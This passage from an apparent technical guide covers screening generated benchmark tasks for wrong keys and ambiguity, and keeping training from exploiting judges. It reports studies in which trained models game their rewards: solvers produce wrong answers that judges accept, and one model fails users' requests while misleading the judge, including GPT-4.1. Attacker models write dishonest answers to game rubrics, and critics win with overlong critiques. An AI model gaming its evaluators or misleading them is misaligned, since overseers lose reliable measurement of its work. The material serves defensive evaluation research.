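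These were images with human labels rather than generated tasks, and the concentration can be much weaker elsewhere. *MMGist* (2026) reports results for 12 vision-language models on 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks. For 695 of the questions, no model gave the correct answer, and a manual check confirmed defects in 27.8% of those. This share depends on how many answer keys are wrong and how strong the solvers are, so builders have to measure it on their own tasks.

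### Discrimination

Hard tasks and broken ones can have the same solve rate, but they often differ in which models succeed. In the invented table below, 1 means the model's answer was scored correct. The second column gives each model's score on the rest of the benchmark.

| Model | Rest of benchmark | Hard task | Ambiguous task | Wrong key | Unsolved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
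| B | 80% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 20% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Discrimination** | | 0.83 | 0.17 | −0.83 | undefined |

A task's discrimination is the correlation between the models' results in its column and their scores on the rest of the benchmark. The first three tasks all have a solve rate of 40%, so a reward for difficulty is the same for all three. On the hard task, the two strongest models succeed. On the ambiguous task, success depends on which reading a model chooses. On the task with the wrong key, the keyed answer is a common mistake, so the weaker models match it and the stronger ones don't. Every model fails the unsolved task, so its results don't vary and its discrimination is undefined.

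A sound task can also have low discrimination. A question about medieval law in a benchmark of mathematics problems would, because legal knowledge has little to do with the other tasks. The measure is also noisy when there are few models. With ten models, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.33, so a sound task can easily have a negative correlation.

### BenchBench

In BenchBench, Zheng and colleagues used discrimination to compare models as benchmark writers. Six generators wrote tasks in computer science, mathematics, medicine and theory of mind (reasoning about what other people believe). Each worked from a summary of the topics and terms in an existing benchmark, with quotas for topic, format, difficulty and deliberately tricky tasks. There were nine versions of these subjects, some in Chinese and some involving images. Two more generators, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok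 4.1 Fast, wrote tasks for English computer science. The generators wrote 16,669 tasks in total, which a panel of ten solvers (twelve for English computer science) attempted.

Zheng and colleagues scored answers with fixed rules where possible and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the rest against the answer key. They instructed it to declare a task broken when it was uncertain. A separate quality judge read some of the tasks, with their keys and a few solvers' answers, and labelled each task clean, badly posed, ambiguous or wrongly keyed. After removing tasks that failed these checks or basic format rules, they had 14,893 left.

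The checks removed 20% of the tasks that generators had labelled hardest, compared with 4% of those labelled easiest. They also removed 19% of the deliberately tricky tasks, compared with 8% of the standard ones. The counts are consistent with two explanations: harder tasks could break more often, or the quality judge could be more likely to flag sound tasks when it finds them difficult.

| Generator | Dropped as broken | Mean discrimination | Tasks with negative discrimination |
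|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 | 9.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 | 7.8% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14.1% | 0.189 | 12.3% |

Zheng and colleagues calculated discrimination only for the tasks they kept and could score by a fixed rule. Across generators, the correlation between discrimination and the share of tasks dropped is about −0.62, so generators that wrote more broken tasks tended to have less discriminating tasks left. The researchers infer that many tasks look hard because they are invalid or ambiguous.

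That is plausible, but six generators provide little evidence for it. A correlation of this size could easily arise by chance, and most of it comes from GPT-5 mini. Among the other five generators, the correlation is about −0.15. The generators' ranking also changes between subjects. Qwen3-Next has the worst average in the table but wrote the most discriminating tasks in Chinese computer science, at 0.434.

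How well a model answered questions was a poor guide to how well it wrote them, with a rank correlation of about 0.37 across at most eight models that did both. *Ask-E* found a somewhat closer link when it had five models write mathematics questions that exactly one of two solvers could answer. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also did best, succeeding 44.9% of the time. But the small Qwen3.5-4B succeeded 27.2% of the time, slightly more than Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite at 25.2%. Builders should therefore choose a generator by comparing candidates on a trial batch of tasks instead of picking the model with the highest benchmark scores.

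Most solvers did slightly better on tasks written by their own model family. In English computer science, the GPT solvers scored 2.6 percentage points higher on GPT-written tasks than on the rest, but Claude scored 9.1 points lower on Claude-written tasks. Claude's tasks were harder for the panel as a whole, but only by about three points, so their difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Own-family scores therefore reflect both the difficulty of the tasks and any advantage from familiar writing.

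Two people also reviewed 150 of the tasks, 25 from each of the six main generators. Of the 146 that both rated, at least one reviewer found a fatal flaw in five, or 3.4%. The automatic checks had dropped 10.7% of all tasks, and the sample covered a range of automatically rated quality, so many of the dropped tasks may have been usable. The reviewers agreed on 97.3% of the tasks, but their agreement beyond chance was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Five flawed tasks are too few to establish which generator produces the most flaws.

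### Asking other models for the answer

The simplest automatic screen is to give the question to independent models and keep it only if they agree on the answer key, as PROPEL did with its two reference models. *Ask-E* has Gemini 3.1 Pro answer each final question three times and discards the question unless all three answers agree. Fewer than 1% of sessions failed this test. Regrading every session with Claude Opus 5 changed no question writer's success rate by more than 0.6 points, so the results depended little on which model supplied the key.

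Agreement is less useful for ambiguous tasks. In the vague ferry question, six of eight attempts said Saturday. Three new attempts with the same odds would all agree 44% of the time, almost always on Saturday. When they agree and the key comes from that agreement, as in *Ask-E*, the question passes with the answer to its most popular reading as the key.

The screen also discards hard tasks. If a reference model answers a sound task correctly 60% of the time, three independent attempts will all be right only 22% of the time. A benchmark meant to challenge the best models would lose most tasks of this difficulty. The builder can loosen the rule to accept a task when any one attempt matches its key, but then more tasks with wrong keys will pass. Under either rule, a task with a wrong key can still pass if the reference models make the same mistake.

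### Strong models failing where weak ones succeed

Another screen looks for negative discrimination, as in the wrong-key column of the invented table. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied it to 114 models and 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Item response theory is a set of methods from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. In their version, a model of ability $\theta$ matches the key with probability

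$$P = c + (d-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ controls how steeply the curve rises. The floor $c$ allows for guessing. The ceiling $d$ is the probability that an arbitrarily strong model matches the key.

Land and Bikel fit the curve to each question twice. The first fit sets $d=1$, which assumes that strong enough models always match the answer key, and the second sets $d=0$, which assumes that they never do. If the second fit explains the results better, the method flags the question. A hard question with a correct key should fit the first curve, even if few models solve it.

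The method flags questions where strong models reject the answer key. It flagged 874 questions, and 81% of them had a wrong key or no single defensible answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% had a wrong key. These figures rely on verdicts from GPT-5.4, which summarised the opinions of several strong models. Strong models therefore influenced both the flags and the verdicts, so if they share a misconception, the reported precision will be too high.

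A builder can get much of the benefit by simply ranking questions by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the answer key. This gave 91.5% precision in the top 200. Counting disagreement among all models gave only 73.5%, since weak models also disagree with correct keys. Ranking by the correlation used to measure discrimination gave 88%.

This screen can only find a wrong key if some weaker models' answers match it. Land and Bikel had to exclude questions where every general-purpose model gave the same answer, because those results left no pattern to fit. The screen can also miss wrong keys that a strong model has memorised. One reward model, a network trained to score answers, matched the suspected wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks.

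When only two models are compared, a reversal, in which the weaker model solves a task that the stronger one fails, is weak evidence that the task is broken. In *Ask-E*, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 853 questions that exactly one of two solvers answered correctly, and the weaker solver was the correct one on 8.8% of them. When one solver had fewer than 4 billion parameters and the other more than 8 billion, the share was 3.1%. A loop that keeps tasks because a particular strong solver failed them will produce many reversals by chance, so the screen should use new attempts and, if possible, models that had no part in the selection.

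### Tasks that nobody solves

Unsolved tasks are the hardest to sort automatically, and discarding them all loses sound tasks along with broken ones. In *MMGist*, discarding all 695 unsolved questions would have removed about 193 with confirmed defects and 502 without. It would also have kept any question with a wrong answer key if at least one model gave that wrong answer.

Another model's attempt at an unsolved task does little to show whether the task is hard or broken, unless that model is stronger than the solvers or has information they lack, such as the documents used to write the question. A proof or a working program is much better evidence that the task can be solved, because people or programs can check it without having to find it. Some generators therefore produce the solution before they write the question.

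### BenchEvolver: starting from a solution

CoDA-Bench began with numerical results that already existed, while the system in *BenchEvolver* (2026) creates new solutions by changing programs that solve existing coding problems. A model rewrites the old solution so that it needs a different method, then runs the new program to produce example outputs and writes a question that the program answers. It also writes hidden tests, whose expected outputs come from the same program.

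In one original problem, the solver has a list of numbers and must count the lists that have the same differences between neighbours and stay within given bounds. Every such list is the original shifted by a constant, so the answer is the size of the overlap between a set of intervals. The new version replaces subtraction with XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit. The valid starting values no longer form one interval, so the old method fails and the solver has to work through the bits. The problem statement is no vaguer than before, and the extra difficulty comes from the computation.

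A working program guarantees that some answer exists, but the problem statement may describe a different problem from the one the program solves. To check this, the system gives a model only the statement and has it write a slow, exhaustive program. Separately, a model predicts the example outputs from the statement. If these disagree with the original program, the system tries to repair the faulty part, up to three times in total. It then runs the slow program on the hidden tests that the program can finish in time. These checks can miss a bug that appears only on large inputs, or a misunderstanding that affects the original program, the slow program and the predicted outputs alike.

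Exhaustive programs rarely work for scientific problems. For tasks based on SciCode, a scientific coding benchmark, the system gives a model up to three attempts to solve the new question from its statement. The question passes if the best attempt passes at least half of the hidden tests. This catches statements that leave out something essential, but a task could pass with half its tests wrong.

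The researchers compared three approaches on 65 original problems, with GPT-5.4-mini as the generator. Claude Opus 4.7 then judged whether the accepted tasks were valid.

| Approach | Problems that led to an accepted task | Accepted tasks judged valid |
|---|---|---|
| Question first | 29 | 79.3% |
| Solution first, no memory of earlier attempts | 37 | 86.2% |
| Solution first, with memory | 45 | 97.7% |

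These figures describe tasks that had already passed a test of difficulty, so a broken share of 2.3% is low. However, that share is a model's estimate, and other generators did less well. Between 89.9% and 96.7% of their accepted coding tasks were valid. For scientific tasks, the range across all generators was 88.9% to 98.2%.

Expert ratings also provide evidence of difficulty that doesn't depend on models failing. Six experts in competitive programming reviewed original and new problems without knowing which were which. On average, they rated the new problems harder (3.21 out of 5, compared with 1.83 for the originals) and clearer (4.83, compared with 4.45). If the new problems were broken, the experts would probably have rated them harder but less clear.

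The researchers used the system to build LiveCodeBench-Plus, which contains 64 new problems and 27 difficult ones from the original LiveCodeBench. Across eight models, the average success rate fell from 87.0% on the original hard problems to 45.7% on the versions derived from them. Scores on LiveCodeBench-Plus ranged from 27.5% to 62.6%.

Some of the change in ranking may come from using GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the solvers to select the hard problems. Qwen 3.7 Max, which wasn't used for selection, scored lowest of the eight models on the originals and second-highest on the new versions. But DeepSeek V4 Pro wasn't used either, and its score dropped the most, so selection can't be the whole explanation.

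A new problem entered the benchmark only if the eight models' combined success rate on it was between 5% and 75%. The lower limit removes many tasks with wrong tests, but also any sound tasks that none of the eight models can solve. This limit suggests that the researchers didn't fully trust the earlier checks. A judge also screened candidates for ambiguity, artificial difficulty and near-duplicates, and people reviewed the final problems for correctness and quality.

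### BeTaL: tuning a template

In BeTaL, the method in *Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025), people define the kind of task in advance and a language model only adjusts the settings. The method starts with a template and a program that turns any valid settings into tasks with computed answer keys. For spatial reasoning, the program places particles on a grid, then moves and rotates them, and the task is to work out where they end up. The settings include the grid size and the number and type of moves.

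The user chooses a target accuracy for a particular solver. The generator proposes settings, the program creates a small set of tasks, and the solver attempts them. The generator then receives the gap between the solver's accuracy and the target, and proposes new settings. After ten rounds, the system keeps the settings that came closest and uses them to create a new, larger set of tasks.

The researchers tested targets of 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% on spatial reasoning, arithmetic and simulated airline customer service, with o4-mini as the solver. The table shows the average distance from the target on the new tasks, in percentage points. The random search also used feedback by returning to settings that had worked well.

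| Method | Arithmetic | Spatial reasoning | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 13.1 | 8.4 | 21.3 |
| BeTaL with GPT-5 | 9.0 | 5.3 | 13.2 |
| BeTaL with Claude Opus 4.1 | 11.8 | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| BeTaL with Grok 4 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 10.3 |

Dsouza and colleagues describe this as a two- to fourfold improvement over the baselines. Compared with the random search, the improvement is 1.1- to 2.8-fold, and the uncertainty is large because they ran each experiment only three times. The airline results may be better than they look, because with just 50 tasks in the final set, sampling error would make even perfect settings miss the target by about five points on average.

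BeTaL avoids some of the selection problem because it selects settings rather than individual failures. The final tasks are new, so unlucky attempts during the search can't determine which tasks enter the benchmark. But the feedback contains only the solver's accuracy, so the search can still reach a low target accuracy with settings that often produce unsolvable or ambiguous tasks. Dsouza and colleagues assume that the program's answer keys are correct without testing this.

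A task with a correct answer key may still not measure what its builder intended. In the arithmetic tasks, the solver must find a series of operations that turns a given starting number into a given final number. Each operation that needs two numbers uses the current number twice, so subtraction always gives zero. If the intended series of ten operations ends in zero, the solver can get there with one subtraction. The checker correctly accepts this answer, but the task is far easier than its settings were meant to make it. The researchers attribute the poor results at the hardest arithmetic setting to such shortcuts.

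BeTaL needs a judge to score answers only when there is no computed answer key, a case the experiments didn't cover. Before the search begins, someone has to decide whether the template is clear, realistic and free of shortcuts. A mistake in the template can affect every task it produces, but correcting the template fixes them all. A builder with a few hours of expert time should therefore probably spend them on the template before checking individual tasks.

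## Keeping training from exploiting the judge

Calibration measures the judge on outputs that the models produce before the loop starts. Training then shifts the models' outputs toward whatever the judge rewards. If the judge accepts 5% of wrong answers at first, a model rewarded for acceptance will learn to give more of the wrong answers that the judge accepts. The judge's false acceptance rate then rises, even though the judge hasn't changed.

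*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured this rise with a hidden check that neither the judge nor the training used. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, both solved and judged school mathematics questions from GSM8K. In each of two rounds, it wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, then accepted or rejected them without seeing an answer key. Training made answers like the accepted ones more likely. The hidden check tested whether the model's answers to 1,319 separate questions exactly matched the true answers.

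Zhou also suppressed the solver's written reasoning by asking for a short structured answer. This kept the solver's accuracy near 20% on questions it can mostly solve when it reasons, so the judge had many wrong answers it could accept.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that were correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepted | 65.1% | 90.6% |

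The first two rows of post-training results are averages over three runs, and the last row comes from one of those runs. When Zhou rewarded exact-match correctness instead, the judge's acceptance rate barely moved and accuracy rose by three points. The reward from the judge, not the training method, therefore caused the inflation.

A judge that accepts 65% of wrong answers is easy to exploit and would fail any sensible calibration. Llama-3.1-8B, which at first accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, showed a weaker effect. The outcome also varied by chance. When Gemma-3-12B played both roles, approval rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, with no significant change in accuracy, but didn't rise in the other two. One trial run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a training loop is safe.

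### How far approval can exceed accuracy

The gap between approval and accuracy has a ceiling. With $a$, $f$ and $r$ again standing for the solver's accuracy and the judge's false acceptance and false rejection rates, the judge's pass rate is

$$p = a(1-r) + (1-a)f,$$

so the gap is

$$p - a = (1-a)f - ar \le 1-a.$$

The inequality holds because $f$ can't exceed 1 and $ar$ can't be negative. In other words, the judge can overstate accuracy only by passing wrong answers, so the gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers. At an accuracy of 0.20, the gap can be at most 0.80, and the measured gap was 0.74.

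When Zhou let the solver reason in writing, its accuracy on a related set of questions started at 0.84, so the ceiling was 0.16, and the gap was only 0.09. A loop that looks for hard tasks raises the ceiling because harder tasks lower the solver's accuracy. If accuracy falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the ceiling doubles from 0.4 to 0.8.

### Other judges and panels

The wrong answers weren't tailored to one judge's quirks. Zhou gave them to other models that had played no part in the training:

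| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Panel of three families, all must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The panel combined the original Qwen3-4B judge with Llama and Gemma. Its 55% comes from the mildest of three training runs, and the average across all three was 65%. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, the panel would have accepted about 47% in the mildest run. But the judges tended to accept the same wrong answers, including 117 that none of them had accepted before training.

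Using the panel as the reward didn't help. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. Accuracy didn't change. Zhou's explanation is that each judge responds to how plausible an answer looks, so training that makes wrong answers more plausible raises every judge's acceptance rate. Agreement between judges therefore can't replace a hidden check during training.

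### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to recompute the answer before scoring also gave weak protection. On a smaller set of 128 questions, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers after training. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the solver's, and to accept only a match. False acceptance fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the solver's answer throughout.

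If the judge works out its answer independently, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself. Its false acceptance rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those questions:

$$f \le 1 - q,$$

where $q$ is the judge's accuracy as a solver. Here $q$ was 0.93, so the limit was 0.07. The recomputing judge's 0.719 was ten times that limit, which means that it was following the answer in front of it. A builder can run the same test by having the judge solve a sample of questions blind, then comparing its error rate with its false acceptance rate.

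Zhou also used a blind version of this judge, which isn't shown the solver's answer, as the training reward. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The solver's accuracy stayed almost flat, so the better reward prevented the inflation without making the solver more capable. Some of the improvement may be due to extra reasoning, because in the runs with Gemma as the solver, the blind judge had 2,048 tokens for reasoning and the ordinary judge had 256.

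Having the judge commit to its own solution first depends on the judge being able to solve the task. Zhou tested this on recent programming problems without any training, by choosing the candidate program that a judge rated highest. With 16 candidates per problem, Qwen3-1.7B's approval exceeded the true pass rate by 0.588. Committing to a solution first raised that gap to 0.637, because most of the small model's own solutions were wrong, but lowered Qwen3-8B's gap from 0.378 to 0.227. A gap remained partly because two correct programs can look different, so they can't be compared by checking for an exact match.

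Committing first also makes a weak judge reject correct answers. If the judge can solve a task only 40% of the time and the solver gets it right half the time, the judge will confirm about 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, of the attempts, so the task looks much harder than it is. If the judge can't solve the task at all, it rejects every correct answer. A generator rewarded for solver failures would therefore drift towards tasks the judge can't solve.

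### From solvers to generators

Zhou trained only a solver. A generator that writes its own answer keys has a similar incentive to exploit the judge, because it needs the judge to approve each question and proposed answer. The judge in Multi-Agent Evolve, from Chen and colleagues, could be exploited in the same way, since it scores questions with no reference to check them against.

The bound also applies to drafts. If $s$ is the share of drafts that are sound, the judge's pass rate for drafts can exceed $s$ by at most $1-s$. In Zhou's experiment, the share of correct answers stayed roughly constant. With a generator, the share of sound drafts could fall, because a convincing wrong answer key passes the judge and also makes solvers fail.

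The earlier gate gives −0.2 to a rejected task and a reward equal to difficulty to an accepted one. If a draft's wrong key is a common mistake that two of eight attempts match, its measured difficulty is 0.75. If the judge accepts such keys 65% of the time, Zhou's starting rate, the draft's average reward is 0.42, about the same as the 0.43 for a sound task of medium difficulty that the judge rejects one time in ten. At Zhou's final rate of 91%, the draft's average reward rises to 0.66. A rule that gives no reward to unsolved tasks wouldn't help, because the two attempts that match the wrong key count as solves.

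There is direct evidence that trained generators exploit their rewards, but it doesn't test this inference. For example, when Bailey and colleagues left out the judge, their generator drifted to convoluted theorems. It produced far more problems that the solver could train on, but the solver's projected ceiling on the target theorems was 65.5%, compared with 67.1% with the judge. This 1.6-point benefit is small, since the researchers treat differences below 1.1 points with caution.

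The judge prevented that drift even though it stayed frozen for 200 rounds, which is encouraging. However, it rated only relevance and clarity, and Lean made wrong answer keys impossible. In *CompassPlay* (2026), where the reward came from progress on reference problems, a generator that saw the problem behind its reference learned to copy that problem. Adding a novelty factor to the reward suppressed the copying. Neither study tracked how often a judge accepted broken tasks as a generator trained against it, which a benchmark builder needs to know.

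### Reasoning judges

Judges that reason at length before giving a score agree better with reference labels. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues tested whether such judges are also harder to exploit. Their reference judge, the large model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores, some with written reasoning and some without. Each small judge then supplied the reward for training other models to answer open-ended requests, and the reference judge scored the trained models' answers.

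Models trained with the non-reasoning judges eventually exploited them at every judge size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The training judge's scores rose towards the maximum of 9 while the reference judge's scores fell, and using a larger judge only delayed the fall. Models trained with reasoning judges of 4 or 8 billion parameters scored well with both judges, so the training appeared to have worked.

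The researchers read 100 outputs from one of these models and found that it consistently failed to do what users had asked and misled the judge about it. The exploit worked on the stronger reference judge even after they rewrote that judge's instructions to target it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. The model, a trained Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.6% in creative writing on that benchmark, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The other two models trained this way scored lower.

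Agreement on a fixed test set did little to predict how judges would hold up in training. A 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge with a scoring rubric for each request reached 89.7 on a chance-corrected agreement scale where 100 is perfect, and an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 89.3. Training against the non-reasoning judge produced outputs that the reference judge scored poorly, while training against the reasoning judge produced outputs that the reference judge wrongly scored highly. Calibration can rule out a bad judge, but a good result doesn't show that the judge will withstand training.

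The results also show that a more capable judge is not enough as the hidden check, so for open-ended tasks at least part of that check has to come from people. The small reasoning judges had learned from the reference judge's reasoning, which may have helped the exploit transfer. Judges trained without that reasoning led to outputs that the reference judge rated poorly. But GPT-4.1 had no such connection to the training and still preferred the misleading outputs.

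### When the generator writes the scoring rubric

Tasks with open-ended answers often come with a rubric, a list of criteria and points that a judge applies to each answer. If a generator writes the rubric, the rubric may have flaws that give bad answers high scores even when the judge applies it correctly.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces 169 tasks that ask for a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support, so an honest answer has to point this out. A model writes a rubric from the question and evidence, then an attacker model reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to score as high as possible. A judge scores this answer and a prepared honest one. The rubric fails if the attacker's answer scores at least as high as the honest one and a separate checker finds unsupported claims in the attacker's answer.

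In one task, the question asked for the probability that a drug prevents COVID-19, but the evidence included no prevention trials. The rubric gave credit for "0.0%", treating the absence of trials as no chance of benefit. The attacker's answer of 0.0% scored 100, while the honest answer, that no probability could be derived, scored 36. The benchmark was meant to detect this mistake, but with this rubric it would reward models for making it.

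Across 150 of the tasks, attackers exploited 8% to 26% of the rubrics from each of eleven generators. On 45 tasks selected because rubrics had failed on them before, the lowest rate for any generator was 36%. Rubrics based on each task's stored rules about what an honest answer may claim had no failures on the same 45 tasks, so it is possible to write rubrics for these tasks that don't fail.

The measured failure rates depend heavily on the checker. Qin and colleagues kept one generator's 45 rubrics, the attacks and the judge's scores the same, and changed only the checker's configuration. The failure rate rose from 33.3% to 75.6% with one alternative configuration and to 66.7% with another. The generator with the lowest rate, Opus 5, was also the model used as attacker and checker. The results are better evidence that generated rubrics can reward dishonest answers than evidence of how often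 they do.

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*. Their generator writes medical tasks with rubrics, and nearly 99% of these pairs counted as exploitable. Their test is stricter, though, because a rubric passes only if an honest answer scores at least 0.20 higher than one written to exploit the rubric. Narrower wins for the honest answer count as failures.

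Their system tries to repair each failing task up to twice, then uses it for training even if the attacker still wins. A benchmark can't keep such tasks, but keeping them was acceptable for training. A 27-billion-parameter solver trained on the system's tasks scored 12.4 points higher on physician-written clinical tasks than one trained on unrepaired tasks from a fixed prompt, though the attacks and repairs weren't the only difference between the two loops. For a 9-billion-parameter model, adding the attacker to a loop that already revised its tasks and rubrics contributed 2.7 of the 10.9 points gained.

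### J-Zero: retraining the judge

A fixed judge gives the other models a fixed target. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) retrains the judge in every round, together with the generator and solver. Its judge is a network that outputs a score for an answer, not a language model that writes a verdict.

The generator earns more when the judge scores the solver's answers poorly. If $\bar{s}$ is the average score, between 0 and 1, and $\rho$ is a penalty for resembling other tasks in the batch, then the reward is

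$$R = \begin{cases} \max(0,\ 1-\bar{s}-\rho) & \text{if the task has the right format},\\ -1-\rho & \text{otherwise}. \end{cases}$$

The format check only confirms that the required tags contain a task, and nothing checks whether the task is clear or solvable. With no repetition penalty, an unanswerable question whose answers average 0.1 gets a reward of 0.9, while a sound one whose answers average 0.5 gets 0.5. The system later trains the solver on the tasks with the widest spread of scores. This probably removes many unanswerable questions, but only after the generator has been rewarded for them.

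Retraining the judge on its own verdicts could reinforce its mistakes, so Chu and colleagues instead retrain it on pairs of answers whose ranking should be known from how the loop produced them. In one kind of pair, the solver's answer ranks above the generator's answer to the same task, because only the solver is trained to answer well. In the other, an answer assembled from solved subtasks ranks above one that the solver wrote in one go.

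The second assumption was wrong at first. Chu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the answers, and in the first round it chose the assembled one only 21.1% of the time, excluding ties. The figure passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%. For the first kind of pair, agreement began at 87.9% and fell to about 66%. Anyone copying this method should check a sample of the pairs before training on them, and could leave out the assembled answers until they are better.

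The trained solver, Qwen3-4B-Base, improved on both kinds of benchmark:

| | Benchmarks with checkable answers | Open-ended benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| Trained with a frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Trained with a retrained judge | 54.4 | 20.8 |

The two versions improved together for about three rounds. The version with the frozen judge then levelled off, while the version with the retrained judge kept improving through the tenth. Retraining the judge added 1.7 points on the checkable benchmarks, which are the better evidence. The gain on open-ended benchmarks was larger but should be treated more cautiously, because one of them, Arena-Hard-V2, uses a judge that preferred misleading outputs in the study by Liu and colleagues. Chu and colleagues didn't measure whether the generated tasks were sound, so J-Zero's results support retraining a judge to train solvers,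 but not relying on the generated tasks as a benchmark.

Training can also exploit rewards that don't use a judge. *G-Zero* (2026), one of J-Zero's baselines, rewards the generator when a hint it writes changes the solver's response. It needed a length penalty to stop the generator from earning that reward with very long text.

Another option is to retrain the judge using trusted examples. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to distinguish reference answers from a solver's answers, while training the solver to write answers the judge would mistake for reference answers. With a large enough judge and enough training, this worked as well as training with a verifier on multiplication, arithmetic puzzles in code, and chemical formulas. A builder could try the same method with expert-written tasks as the references. But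 the judge would reward resemblance to those tasks, and a subtly ambiguous question can closely resemble a good one.

### Debate before the verdict

In a debate, a critic argues against an answer before the judge decides. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash as both solver and critic, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The researchers used correct answers only as a hidden check.

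Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became less closely correlated with correctness. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when training used the correct answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Holding accuracy near its peak is the more useful result, since a builder without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

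The judge's strength still mattered. When Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning and limited its verdicts to under 50 words, the solver exploited it faster. Letting the solver reply to the critic partly made up for the weaker judge.

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a length limit, the critic won on almost every problem by writing very long critiques. Limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words prevented this, but a short critique may not have room to explain a subtle error. Several simpler remedies failed. Having the judge compare two solutions led to faster exploitation, and requiring numbered steps lowered peak accuracy. Using a fixed critic instead of training one was no better than having no critic.

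A fixed critic can still help when no model is training against the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with letting the solver argue for its own answer, on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, the critic cut the false acceptance rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and left false rejections about the same. In the other two pairings, it had no effect.

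Debate helped in three of the five pairings of critic and judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a builder can use labelled cases to test whether both conditions hold before adding a critic. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one critique may be enough when the judge is only labelling answers.

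For task generation, the critic would argue that a draft task is broken, which none of these experiments tried. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to quibble over ambiguous wording in problems, though in their mathematics setting this usually failed to win a majority of verdicts. A critic of draft tasks would have an even stronger incentive to quibble, and it could persuade the judge to reject sound questions. The builder would have to track false rejections as well as false acceptances.

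In a blog post with the same title as the debate paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will find flaws in it unless something in the process prevents this. This hypothesis fits their own runs, in which every solver trained without a critic learned to exploit the judge. Builders should plan for the judge to fail at some point during training.

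### What to monitor and when to stop

Before training, a builder can estimate how vulnerable the loop is to exploitation of the judge. Zhou multiplies the judge's false acceptance rate by the share of answers that are wrong. Ranking the tested settings by this product also ranked them by how badly training inflated the judge's approval. For draft tasks, the corresponding number is the share of all drafts that are broken but pass. It gives a rough ordering, so it can help a builder choose between two judges but can't predict how many rounds of training will be safe.

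In each round, people should label a fresh random sample of the drafts that the judge passed, without seeing the judge's scores. Rescoring the original calibration set isn't enough, because the generator wrote those drafts before training. People should also label a sample of the tasks that would enter the benchmark, since selecting for difficulty raises the share of broken tasks. If the judge also scores answers, people should check some of those verdicts too, including rejections, in case the rejected answers were correct.

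The builder should also read the highest-scoring outputs. *Debate as Reward* (2026) trained a model to propose scientific ideas. The average reward stayed near zero for six epochs, then climbed to almost 1.0 by the eleventh. The researchers read samples with full marks and found no substance in them. Liu and colleagues saw a similar late acceleration after 700 to 1,000 training steps, so a short trial could have missed it.

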